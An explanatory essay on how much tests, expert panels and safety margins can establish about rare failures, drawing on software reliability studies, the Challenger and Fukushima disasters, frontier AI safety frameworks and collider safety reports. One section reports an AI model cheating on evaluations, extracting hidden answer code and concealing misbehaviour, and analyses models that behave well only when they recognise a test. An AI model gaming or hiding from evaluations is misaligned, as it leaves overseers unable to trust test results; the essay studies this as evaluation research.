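They also examined a way round the limit that closely resembles step-by-step review. Three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system fails only if at least two versions are wrong at the same moment. If the program runs every second, each version fails once in a million runs, and the failures are independent, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. Engineers can feasibly test whether each version meets its one-in-a-million rate, so the system's much lower failure rate seems easy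 to establish. If the failures are not independent, the system's chance of failing in an hour could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

Testing also can't establish that the versions fail independently. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 10,000 hours, and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would most likely show no joint failure. Engineers who took this as proof of independence would claim about 3 joint failures in 100 million hours, a rate more than 300 times too low. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

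Littlewood and Strigini's explanation is that some inputs are harder than others. If one version gets an input wrong, the input is probably difficult, so another version is more likely to get it wrong too, even if the two teams never spoke.

### What has changed since

The number of trials is no longer the main obstacle for many systems. Butler and Finelli had already noted that testing could support very low failure rates for a system that receives few inputs, if testers can run those inputs quickly. The database agent is such a system because it gets only about 1,000 risky instructions a year. Running 20 simulated copies, each taking a minute per instruction, would test 30,000 instructions in about a day.

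But Littlewood and Strigini (2011), returning to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observed that when simulated trials are easy to run, the doubt shifts to the simulated surroundings and to the program that decides whether each trial succeeded. If that program checks only that the agent deleted tables nobody had opened for 90 days, it will count the deletion of the tax records as a success, and 30,000 clean trials will provide no evidence about that danger.

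Littlewood and Strigini also clarified that the strongest reliability claim anyone can justify for software depends on the system and the evidence. Other writers had often misread them as setting a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands. They still thought their basic message held, and found it discouraging that requirements had become stricter. The protection system of a proposed British reactor was allowed at most one failure in a billion demands, compared with one in 10 million for the Sizewell B reactor 20 years earlier.

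A newer approach, conservative Bayesian inference, uses prior trust more rigorously. Assessors state only the beliefs that their evidence supports. The analyst then works out the least favourable conclusion consistent with those beliefs and the test results.

Suppose reviewers of the database agent's design think there is a 50% chance that its failure rate is at most 1 in 100,000, and make no other judgment about the rate. The company wants to claim a rate of at most 1 in 10,000. In the worst case consistent with the reviewers' belief, the rate is equally likely to be 1 in 100,000 or just above 1 in 10,000. A system with the lower rate would complete 30,000 trials without a failure about 74% of the time, and one with the higher rate about 5% of the time. If the agent completes the trials without a failure, the probability that the claim is true is therefore at least 0.74/(0.74 + 0.05), or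 about 94%. If the reviewers had given the lower rate only a 10% chance, that minimum would be only about 62%.

Doubts about the tests can go into the same calculation. Suppose the reviewers with even odds assign five of their 50 percentage points for a bad system to the possibility that it is worse than the limit but would almost certainly pass this series of tests, because all the trials share one outcome. The 94% then falls to about 84%. Using a nuclear plant's protection system as their example, Salako and Zhao likewise found that assuming the tests are independent can make an assessment "extremely optimistic".

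Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that the method's caution is relative, because the least favourable assumptions depend on the statistical model and may differ from one claim to another. The method also interprets the reviewers' beliefs cautiously but does not correct them, so if those beliefs are too optimistic, the result will be too.

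### Tests of AI models

Littlewood and Strigini warned that a program's reliability is always specific to an environment, and that nobody knew how to convert a reliability figure from one environment to another. An AI agent's environment changes partly in response to the agent. Staff who see it handle simple clean-ups will give it harder ones, and an attacker will look for instructions it gets wrong.

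The agent also changes. If the supplier replaces the underlying model every six months, the company collects about 500 risky instructions on each version, and 500 cases without a failure support a limit on the failure rate of only about 1 in 170. To carry over results from earlier versions, the company has to assume that the new one is no worse, but Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that even a small repair to ordinary software can introduce a new fault.

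A more unusual problem arises if the model can distinguish tests from real use. Suppose it misbehaves with probability p in real use, behaves perfectly whenever it recognises a test, and fails to recognise a share u of tests. It then misbehaves in a given test with probability p × u, so n clean tests support an upper limit on p of about 3/(n × u). If the model fails to recognise 1% of tests, 30,000 clean tests support the same limit as 300 would if it recognised none. If it recognises every test, clean results put no limit on p.

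Testers don't usually know u, and running more trials doesn't help them find it, because a bad system that recognises the tests will pass no matter how many there are. When a system can't recognise the tests, a clean run means that it is either good or lucky, and luck becomes a less plausible explanation as the run gets longer.

This is plausible. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI models can do, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. It had observed the model reasoning about the test environment and listed overt faults such as cheating and concealing misbehaviour. METR found it somewhat reassuring that these faults were visible and that OpenAI had caught and disclosed them. It would worry more if later models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. METR thinks outsiders can't settle this with tests before release, because they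 need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

After a model has been trained to pass a test for deception, a clean result on that test is weak evidence about how the model behaves elsewhere. The training may remove the deception, or it may teach the model to conceal it. *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research* (MIRI, 2025), by a former risk assessor at ExxonMobil, distinguishes evident failures, such as a flat tyre on a moving car, from hidden ones, such as a flat spare. Teaching a model to conceal deception turns an evident failure into a hidden one. The paper also argues for halting work on superintelligence, but the statistical point does not depend on that conclusion.

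He also complains that AI developers have benchmarks instead of the years of failure data that safety engineers usually have. Benchmark tasks are trials too, but they are rarely a sample of the work the model will do. An expert who uses a benchmark score to rate a step has to guess how the tasks relate to that step, as SaferAI's experts did. The expert also relies on the statistical model that produced the score.

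### A time horizon of 11, 71 or 270 hours

METR's measure of AI ability shows how much a score can depend on the analyst's choices. METR gives a model about 230 tasks, mostly in software, and records how often the model succeeds. METR then fits a curve, P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), where t is the time a skilled person needs for the task and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. P(success) is 50% when t equals h, so METR calls h the 50% time horizon. This does not mean that the model can work unattended for that long.

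GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's time horizon depends heavily on how METR scores such attempts.

| Scoring of attempts that involved cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
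|---|---|---|
| Failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Excluding the attempts that involved cheating removed all the data for several of the long tasks that matter most, and 270 hours is far beyond the range the tasks can measure.

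Suppose a panel has to rate a step in an attack that would take a specialist 40 hours. With β at 0.6, which is roughly what METR's figures imply for another model, Claude Opus 4.6, the curve gives a success rate of 32%, 59% or 76%, depending on the scoring. (β would probably change with the scoring too, so these figures are only illustrative.)

Whether a stolen answer should count as a failure depends on the claim. If the developer claims that the model can't do a long piece of research honestly, counting it as a failure is fair. But if the claim is that the model can't get round the company's controls, stealing the answer is an example of that skill, and scoring it as a failure, as METR does by default, could make the model look safer than it is.

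The statistical model can also contain an ordinary mistake. In March 2026, METR corrected an error in its fitting software (METR, 2026). The software had penalized large values of β, which made every fitted curve slightly too flat. For strong models, a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length, and there are few very long tasks to constrain the fit. Removing the penalty cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

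METR then tried other defensible choices. The most striking result came from changing the data for Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was about 12 hours, so that the model had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its record was now strictly better, but its horizon fell to nine hours. The original curve was flat partly because of a few odd failures on easy tasks. Without them, it became steeper and fell to 50% success at a shorter task length. Using only the tasks that METR keeps private reduced the horizon to about seven hours.

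Most of these changes stayed within METR's wide confidence intervals, and METR found and published the mistake itself. It considers task selection a bigger source of uncertainty than the analysis. In January, METR (2026) reported that it had timed people on only five of the suite's 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. No task is longer than 30 hours, so a rating for a 40-hour step is an extrapolation, regardless of any dispute about cheating. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* also calls the tasks contrived and the sample of people too small and biased, though it acknowledges that METR has been open about the tasks being contrived.

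### What the expert adds

Five experts rating the 40-hour step might each look up METR's standard figure and answer 32%. Their agreement would be no stronger evidence than a single rating, because all five ratings would rest on the same calculation. If METR corrected its curve, all five would have to change.

A standard formula shows how correlated errors reduce the value of a panel. If k experts are equally accurate and the correlation between any two of their errors is ρ, their average is about as reliable as that of k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent experts. With a correlation of 0.2, five experts are equivalent to about 2.8 independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, five are equivalent to about 1.2, and a thousand to only about 1.25. If the correlation is 1, a panel of any size is no more reliable than one expert.

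Nobody can measure ρ for a panel that is rating an unprecedented failure, but the organisers can look for signs that it is high. They could ask the experts for a rating before and after showing them METR's figure. If the answers start far apart and then converge on the figure, the statistical model probably accounts for most of the final rating. The organisers could also ask each expert what would change the rating. Experts who would all change their answers in the same way if METR rescored the cheating count as one expert for this purpose.

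Different sources don't guarantee independence either. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, programs written by separate teams failed on the same inputs, and experts with separate data may all misjudge a step because it is hard.

An expert can still help by judging the formula's assumptions. A database engineer may know that staged deletions leave the transaction log intact and real ones don't. A reviewer of the agent's design may have good grounds for the even odds used to start the conservative calculation. METR's conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol is also a judgement of this kind. METR rejected all three of the model's time horizons and relied on other benchmark scores and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing ones. That conclusion is reasonable, but it is not a measurement, and the other scores came from OpenAI, which also had to approve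 the report. According to METR, OpenAI's review changed none of METR's conclusions, but METR warns readers not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

A panel with only one statistical model can still show its judgement. It can keep the 32%, 59% and 76% as separate branches, as earthquake specialists do with rival theories, and have the experts debate how much weight to give each way of scoring the cheating.

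## Ratings that rest on an assumed margin

If the panel can't decide between 32%, 59% and 76% for the 40-hour attack step, it can report the whole range as an error margin, which describes what the experts know about the number. The defenders can also assume that every attacker will get through that step and strengthen the defenses at later steps to match. This leaves a safety margin, which is a part of the system whose size someone chose.

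People rely on both safety margins and error margins to cover what they don't know, and they easily confuse the two. If staff notice a loss within an estimated ten days, the database company's 30-day backups leave a safety margin of at least 20 days. But if the error margin on that estimate runs from five to 15 days, the safety margin could be as little as 15 days.

Before trusting either margin, a reviewer should ask where its size came from, because the number in the final report looks the same whatever its source. The company may have measured how long staff took to notice past losses, or calculated a range from a theory, as the engineer did for the checker. The 30 days may also be a convention, such as the backup software's default setting, or a guess.

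A convention with a good record can deserve trust. Airliner structures must normally withstand 1.5 times the greatest load engineers expect in service. No theory produces exactly 1.5, but generations of aircraft have flown under the rule, and manufacturers test new wings against it. A default setting in backup software has no such record for a company that lets an AI agent delete tables.

### How errors spread through a product

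Suppose the panel is 95% confident that each of its four ratings is within a factor of three of the true value. The range for the whole sequence then depends on how the four errors are related.

If the errors are independent, a rating that is too high will often offset one that is too low. The product of n ratings, each off by a factor of three, is then off by a factor of about 3^√n, or about nine for four ratings. If all the errors are in the same direction, none cancel, and the product of four ratings is off by a factor of 3⁴, or 81.

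| Relation between the errors | Factor for the product | Upper figure per instruction | Upper figure for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 9 | 9 in 10,000 | 59% |
| Correlation of 0.5 | About 32 | 32 in 10,000 | 96% |
| All lean the same way | 81 | 81 in 10,000 | Over 99.9% |

The panel's best estimate for the year is still 9.5% in every row. The gap between the rows also grows with the number of steps. For ten steps, the factor is about 32 if the errors are independent and about 59,000 if they are all in the same direction.

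A single mistaken assumption can push every rating in the same direction. Suppose the experts all assume that next year's work will resemble last year's, but the company buys a competitor and moves the competitor's records into its own database. The agent misreads more instructions because the table names are unfamiliar. Managers leave its delete permission on so it can clean up after the merger. The checker has no history for the new tables, and the backup runs out of space. All four ratings are now too low, and the errors don't offset one another because they all come from the same assumption.

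Conditional ratings account for a common cause such as the one linking the agent and the checker, but they don't help here because all four ratings rest on the same forecast. If the experts say that a merger would change their ratings of several steps, the factor of nine is too small.

### Precise output from a chosen range

Analysts often put experts' ranges into a Monte Carlo simulation, commonly as triangular distributions. A triangular distribution needs only a lowest, a most likely and a highest value. Its probability density rises linearly from the lowest value to the most likely one, then falls linearly to the highest. Analysts like it because experts can supply the three numbers, not because anyone's uncertainty has that shape.

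Nobody asked the experts which shape of distribution they meant, and the choice can more than double the average. If the four triangles run from a third of each rating to three times the rating, and the simulation draws from them independently, the average is about 4.4 in 10,000 per instruction. That is more than four times the product of the most likely values, because each triangle extends much further above its peak than below it. With a lognormal distribution centred on each rating, the rating is as likely to be three times too high as three times too low. If 95% of that distribution's probability lies in the same range, the average is only about 1.9 in 10,000.

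The result also depends on how the simulation draws its four values. If it draws them independently from their triangular distributions, 5% of runs come out above roughly 12 in 10,000. If each run takes all four from the same relative position in their distributions, so that they are high or low together, 5% come out above 38 in 10,000.

A report might give the first result as "4.35 in 10,000, with a 90% interval of 0.8 to 12". Running the simulation a million times instead of a thousand would make the last digit more reliable, but it would provide no evidence that three was the right factor. Adding up many sequences makes the total look even more certain. If the calculation treats the errors in six equally likely sequences as independent, the relative spread of the total is about 2.4 times smaller than that of a single sequence, even if one bad assumption affects all six.

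*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) warns that numerical risk scores can compress uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. The simulation is still useful if the analysts publish the reason for each range and show how the result changes when the errors are correlated.

### A safety factor of three

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had burned through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. Each such joint had two rubber O-rings, about a quarter of an inch thick, to keep the gas in. The designers had not intended the gas to damage the rings at all, but engineers had been finding eroded rings in used boosters since the second shuttle flight in 1981.

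On a space shuttle flight in January 1985, hot gas eroded a booster O-ring to a depth of 0.038 inches. Tests on deliberately cut rings suggested that a ring could lose about three times that depth and still seal, so officials spoke of a safety factor of three.

The night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that cold would make the rings too stiff to seal quickly. They advised against launching below 53°F (12°C), the ring temperature on the coldest earlier flight. After NASA officials objected, Thiokol's managers reversed the advice and cited the threefold threshold in the fax approving the launch. The air temperature at launch was about 36°F (2°C).

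The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the presidential commission that investigated the accident, attacked this use of the term in *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986). He compared the rings to a bridge. Engineers may build a bridge to carry three times its expected load in case the load is heavier or the steel weaker than they think. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the design has already failed, and the bridge has no safety factor rather than a safety factor of three. Feynman wrote that the erosion of the rings was likewise "a clue that something was wrong."

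Feynman also objected to the calculation behind the engineers' confidence. They had fitted a curve relating erosion to heat, but some data points lay at twice the value the curve gave. Erosion twice as deep as predicted was therefore quite possible, and that alone would cut the factor of three to one and a half. The strength of the gas jet depended on holes that formed unpredictably in the joint's putty. The commission also recorded that on an April 1985 flight, gas burned 0.171 inches into a ring in a different joint, where the rocket's nozzle was attached. That was more than four times the depth on which officials had based their factor.

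Tolerating some damage can be reasonable. Aircraft designers assume that small cracks will form, and they schedule inspections to find them before they become dangerous. This works because tests have shown how fast such cracks grow. The shuttle engineers had no comparable knowledge of the rings. Erosion was absent on many flights and varied widely on the others, so the worst erosion so far was a poor guide to how much would occur on the next flight.

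The margin was also for the wrong quantity. It described how much rubber a ring could lose, and officials could infer little from that about how quickly a cold ring would move. Cold rubber springs back slowly, and Challenger's rings probably failed to follow the joint as it opened under pressure in the first moments after ignition. A panel has the same problem when it uses a generous margin on one test to support its rating of a step that depends on something else.

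### The tsunami height at Fukushima

When the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) planned the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in the 1960s, it assumed a maximum tsunami height of 3.1 metres. It based this on one event, a 1960 tsunami from Chile that had reached that height at a port further down the coast. TEPCO placed the first four reactors' main buildings 10 metres above sea level, which seemed to leave a margin of almost seven metres. But it had cut the site down from a bluff about 35 metres high, largely to reach bedrock and make it easier to pump seawater, so the margin was mostly a by-product of those decisions.

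In 2002 the Japan Society of Civil Engineers published a better method for estimating tsunami heights. Engineers simulated known earthquakes many times, varying details such as the depth and angle of the fault, and took the highest wave. The results were on average about twice the heights on record, and the committee that wrote the method decided not to multiply them by a further safety factor. TEPCO calculated a height of 5.7 metres, which it later raised to 6.1.

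The method allowed for uncertainty about the earthquakes on its list. The largest listed earthquake near the plant had a magnitude of 7.9. Doubling the waves from known earthquakes doesn't cover a far larger one where none is on record. Also in 2002, a government research body warned that a major tsunami earthquake could occur anywhere along the trench off that coast. In 2008, TEPCO's engineers applied this warning to the plant and calculated waves of up to 15.7 metres. Before acting on this, their managers asked the civil engineers' society to study the question.

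On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9 earthquake caused a tsunami that reached 14 to 15 metres above sea level around reactors 1 to 4 at Fukushima Daiichi. It flooded the emergency generators and electrical switchgear, and three reactors melted down. A panel that rated each generator's risk of failure separately would have needed to notice that every rating relied on the same assumed wave height, so an error in that assumption would affect them all.

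The mistake looks more obvious now than it did in 2008, when seismologists disagreed about the government warning. Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that the state was not liable. It reasoned that a sea wall designed for the 15.7-metre forecast would probably not have kept out the real tsunami, which came from a much larger earthquake and a different direction. But TEPCO could have protected the plant in ways that depended less on the forecast, such as making the generator rooms watertight. One air-cooled generator on slightly higher ground kept running, and its power saved the site's other two reactors.

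A larger margin protected the Onagawa plant, further north. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, also started from an estimate of about three metres, but built at 14.8 metres after taking advice from outside experts. The experts had no better calculation than TEPCO's, so they chose a height that didn't depend on the calculation being right. The 2011 tsunami reached about 13 metres there, and the earthquake lowered the ground by one metre, which left less than a metre to spare.

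### Thresholds below the dangerous level

AI developers use safety margins too. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that most developers describe dangerous levels of capability in their policies and compare test results with those levels. Some set a lower warning level, because finding out only when a model reached a dangerous level would be too late.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a "critical capability level" as one at which a model without further safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. An "alert threshold" sits below it and should warn the company if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. The company calls the distance between the two a safety buffer. It may set alert thresholds using test results, expert assessments and other information, but the framework contains no formula for the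 buffer's size.

The buffer supports a claim about models not yet tested. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), if a model stays below an alert threshold, the company can assume that models developed before the next regular test won't reach the critical level. The company tests at fixed intervals and when it detects a significant jump in capability.

On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1.27 on a scale set by human performance, compared with 1.04 for Gemini 3 Pro. In one task, it cut a program's running time to 47 seconds, while the human reference solution took 94. Google DeepMind reported that the average score was still below the alert threshold but didn't state the threshold in the model card, so a reader can't tell whether another rise of 0.23 would cross it.

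In cybersecurity, earlier models had already crossed the alert threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more capable still, and the company concluded after additional tests that it remained below the critical level. That may well be right, but once a model has crossed the alert threshold, the assumption about the next model no longer applies, and the claim rests on the extra tests and the judgement of the people who interpret them. The same question may arise at Anthropic, since METR thinks one of Anthropic's early-warning thresholds may already have been crossed.

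Google DeepMind also allows itself to change the threshold after an alert if it judges that the risks are acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level. This can be sensible, because a test may turn out to be easier than its designers thought, and a threshold that every harmless model crosses is useless. But the shuttle's engineers came to accept erosion in the same way. They saw a warning, nothing terrible followed, and they redefined the warning as normal. A developer can guard against this by changing the threshold only for reasons that would have persuaded it before it saw the result.

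*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* raises a more basic doubt about the assumption that models stay under the limit between tests. Some abilities that could make a model dangerous, such as awareness of its own situation, also make it more useful, and the reviewers point out that the developer will therefore be working to increase them. They want a safety case to state which observed behaviour would make it invalid.

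### What the testers failed to bring out

A test can also understate what a model can already do. Testers may give the model poor instructions, too little computing time or the wrong tools, and users may later get much better results from it. Bringing out a model's full ability is called "elicitation", and developers need a margin in case their elicitation falls short.

Google DeepMind says its assessments have to be conservative because others may put much more effort into elicitation than it does. It makes an exception for AI research because it doesn't expect anyone else to try significantly harder than its own staff, and it can also look at how much its models speed up their work. The exception is plausible while the company leads the field, but an outsider could still find a better technique with little effort.

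A developer can estimate how large this allowance should be by giving a second team more time and better tools and seeing how far the score rises. After release, it can also compare the best results outsiders achieve with its own earlier tests. If outsiders' results are typically 1.5 times as high, the allowance for the next model should be at least that large. But outsiders who discover a dangerous ability may not publish it, so this comparison could underestimate the gap.

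### How growth uses up a fixed margin

Suppose a developer decides that a model becomes dangerous when its 50% time horizon reaches 40 hours. The developer sets the alert at 20 hours and tests every six months. The current model's time horizon is 19 hours, so there is no alert.

If horizons double every eight months, the best model at the next test will reach about 32 hours, so the test will trigger the alert before any model reaches the dangerous level of 40 hours. If they double every four months, the best model will reach about 54 hours, having passed 40 after little more than four months. The alert is at half the dangerous level in both cases, but faster progress leaves less time between the alert and the dangerous level.

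The developer can work backwards from the dangerous level to find a better alert. The allowances here are invented, and the example assumes that horizons double every four months.

| What the margin has to cover | Divide by | Alert threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 40 hours |
| Growth over six months until the next test and two months to add safeguards | 4 | 10 hours |
| Users getting 1.5 times as much out of the model as the testers did | 1.5 | 6.7 hours |
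| A true horizon up to twice the measured one | 2 | 3.3 hours |

Dividing by all three allowances is cautious because it assumes that all three errors happen at once. If the errors were independent, a smaller total allowance would be enough. But they may not be, since a model that works differently from its predecessors is both harder to test well and more likely to bring a sudden jump.

An alert at 3.3 hours has a drawback, because today's 19-hour model would already have set it off. The developer can raise the threshold to about eight hours by testing monthly instead of every six months, or it can have the safeguards ready in advance. Leaving the alert at 20 hours is easier, but then the margin covers only about four months of growth and no errors in the test.

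The calculation also assumes that capability grows steadily. But an existing model can become more capable without new training if someone connects it to better tools or gives it more computing time. The developer then has to count that change as a new model.

### The wording of the EU Code

The European Union has written such margins into its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily follow to meet their duties under the AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code, developers of the most advanced models must define measurable tiers of risk, mainly in terms of capability, including at least one that the current model has not reached. They must then include a safety margin when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

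The margin must be "appropriate for the systemic risk" and account for three kinds of uncertainty. The source of the risk may change, for example if the model improves after the assessment. The assessment may be wrong if the testers failed to bring out an ability, or if similar assessments have been inaccurate in the past. The safeguards may fail if someone bypasses them or switches them off.

That is a good list of what a margin has to cover, and it matches much of the calculation above. But the code sets no size for the margin and no method for calculating one, so two developers could describe the same uncertainties, choose very different margins and both call them appropriate. The drafters had a reason not to set a single figure, since it would make little sense for risks as different as biological weapons and mass manipulation.

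The reporting rules may do more to improve the margins. The developer must give the EU's AI Office details of each margin and the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would no longer hold. It must update the report if one of those conditions occurs, and in most cases at least every six months for its most capable models. The European Commission also asks developers to estimate when they will have a model above the highest tier they have reached. An official could use that estimate to assess whether the margin will last until the next report.

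Ziosi and colleagues found that AI developers apply capability thresholds in different ways and often fail to include safety margins. They contrast this with aviation, where a regulator, rather than each company, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

### What a justified margin would need

A margin is the gap between the expected level and the dangerous level, so estimating it requires evidence about both. Shuttle officials knew roughly how deep a cut would stop an O-ring from sealing, but not how deep the next erosion would be. AI developers often have the opposite problem. They can measure a model's score quite well but have little evidence about the score at which danger begins, because critical levels describe effects in the world, such as substantial help to an attacker. Experiments that measure how much a model helps people with a harmful task could show where danger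 begins better than another benchmark would.

The margin also has to be in the quantity the failure depends on. A developer could show this by changing conditions the test held fixed, such as the model's tools, and checking that the score still predicts the behaviour that matters.

The developer should then give a source for each part of the margin, as in the table of allowances, so that a reviewer can replace a guess without discarding the rest. It can also check the total margin by predicting, at each test, the highest score that any model will reach before the next one, and recording whether the prediction held. This record would grow slowly. If no model exceeded the predicted score for ten intervals in a row, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence only that the margin fails in at most about one interval in four, and even that assumes progress doesn't speed up.

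Finally, the developer has to decide in advance what it will do when a model enters the margin, and who can change the threshold. If the team that wants to release the model can change the threshold after seeing the score, it could do so to keep its release date, even though this would weaken the protection the margin provides.

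## The chance that the argument itself is wrong

A panel could justify every rating and margin and still reach a false conclusion if the argument that joins them contains a mistake. Someone may have typed 0.02 into the spreadsheet instead of 0.2, or the panel may have worked from an outdated diagram of the database. The figure of 1 in 10,000 per instruction is therefore the probability of a loss if the panel's argument is sound, and the company also has to consider the case in which the argument is wrong.

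### The formula

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put this point into a formula. X stands for the disaster, and A means that the argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a solid-looking report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of the catastrophe if the report is flawed. The reader should then put the probability at just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. The same reasoning applies to a report that calls a disaster impossible, because that report could also be flawed.

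Correcting for a possible flaw in the argument matters most when the reported risk is very low. The correction might change a risk of 10% to 10.001%, which hardly anyone needs to care about. With a middling estimate, a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower than reported, but an estimate of one in a billion can be too high by only a tiny amount.

Suppose the database company thinks there is a 5% chance that the panel's analysis is unsound, and that if it is, the agent would destroy the records on 1 in 100 risky instructions. The probability of destruction per risky instruction is then 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 6 in 10,000 rather than the panel's 1 in 10,000. About five of those six come from the second term, which doesn't depend on the panel's ratings.

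The analysis is either sound for all 1,000 instructions or unsound for all of them, so the chance of a loss in the year has to be worked out separately for each case. It is 9.5% if the analysis is sound, and a loss is practically certain if it is unsound. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives about 14%.

| Panel's figure per instruction | Figure allowing for an unsound analysis | Chance of a loss in the year |
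|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 6.0 in 10,000 | 14% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 5.1 in 10,000 | 5.9% |
| 1 in a million | 5.0 in 10,000 | 5.1% |
| Zero | 5.0 in 10,000 | 5% |

Better step ratings change only the first term, so the company would still be far above its 1% limit even if the panel refined them for another year. To get below the limit, the company has to make a mistake in the analysis less likely or less harmful. The permanent offline copy would make a mistake less harmful, because it protects the records even if the panel has completely misunderstood the agent.

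### Theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into three parts that can each fail: theory, model and calculation. The theory is the general background, such as Newton's account of gravity. The model applies the theory to one case and specifies what to include, for example the Earth and an asteroid but not the other planets. The calculation produces a number from the model. A theory or model is adequate if it is accurate enough for the purpose, even if it isn't exactly true. If calculation errors are independent of whether the theory and model are adequate, the chance that the argument is sound is P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct).

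Theories, models and calculations have all been wrong in serious work. Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but nobody yet knew that radioactive decay was heating it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test knew the relevant theory, but their model left out the contribution of lithium-7. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted four to eight, and fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars spacecraft because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

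In the database review, the theory includes the assumption that an agent makes mistakes at a stable rate. The model is the set of sequences the panel wrote down, and the calculation is the spreadsheet. A missing sequence is therefore a fault in the model.

To estimate how common such errors are, Ord and colleagues looked at several fields. One analysis of biomedical papers suggested that journals would retract between 1 and 10 of every 1,000 if all papers got as much scrutiny as those in top journals. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1–2% of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors. Ord and colleagues concluded that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a mistake in each simple calculation was not unreasonable.

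None of these figures comes from risk assessments, and they are hard to compare. Retractions understate how common serious flaws are, because a paper is retracted only after somebody notices the flaw. The 11% figure probably overstates how common they are, since most of those errors were slips in rounding or copying. The evidence makes it hard to believe that only one argument in a million is seriously wrong, but the database company can't use it to choose between 1%, 5% and 20%.

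### The collider reports

Ord and colleagues tested their idea on the safety reports for two particle colliders. Some people feared that the first, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven, might create a particle of "strange matter" that would turn the whole Earth into strange matter. A team of physicists replied in 1999 that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout space. If these produced dangerous particles, stars would absorb them and explode more often than astronomers observe. The team put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

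The argument took about 30 steps. If each step had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%. Most errors would not lead to a disaster, so this isn't directly comparable to the reported limit of 2 in a billion. But the risk from a flawed argument would still exceed that limit unless the chance of disaster given a flaw was below about 1 in 1.5 million.

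The experts had missed a serious gap in a crucial argument, although the gap had not concealed any danger. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the survival of the Earth and the stars around it is weaker evidence than it seems. Even if such collisions destroyed most planets, anyone alive to consider the question would be on a planet that had survived. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and found an even lower risk, less than one in a trillion per year.

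The second collider was the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, where the main fear was that it would create black holes. A 2008 safety analysis by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano offered three lines of defence:

1. Several physical theories imply that such tiny black holes would evaporate at once.
2. If they didn't evaporate, they could be dangerous at a collider yet harmless when cosmic rays make them only if they quickly lost their electric charge. Current physics suggests that they couldn't.
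3. If they could do that too, any that were able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Ord and colleagues praised this structure but asked what someone would have to believe to approve the experiment. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths and 6.5 billion people are at risk, the chance of disaster must be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a flaw in the safety argument is 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw must then be below 0.15%. They thought nobody had justified such a low figure and that the safety report should not be the final word.

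### Two more guesses

The formula replaces one uncertain number with three. Ord and colleagues admit that people have very little idea how likely a disaster would be if the collider argument failed. The database company has the same difficulty. If the chance of an unsound analysis is between 1% and 20%, and the failure rate in that case is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 10, the added term could be anywhere from 1 in a million to 2 in 100.

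Both guesses, the chance that the analysis is unsound and the failure rate if it is, also depend on what counts as unsound. If the company counts every typo, the analysis is almost certainly unsound, but the failure rate given a flaw will be close to the panel's original figure. If it counts only errors that overturn the conclusion, a flaw is less likely, but the failure rate given one is higher. Combining the chance of a minor error with the failure rate for a major one would greatly exaggerate the risk.

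The formula is more useful in reverse, as in the collider case. A developer that claims a one-in-a-million risk of failure, but accepts a 1% chance that its analysis is unsound, has to explain why the chance of failure would still be below one in 10,000 if the analysis were wrong. A reviewer can ask for that explanation without knowing either number.

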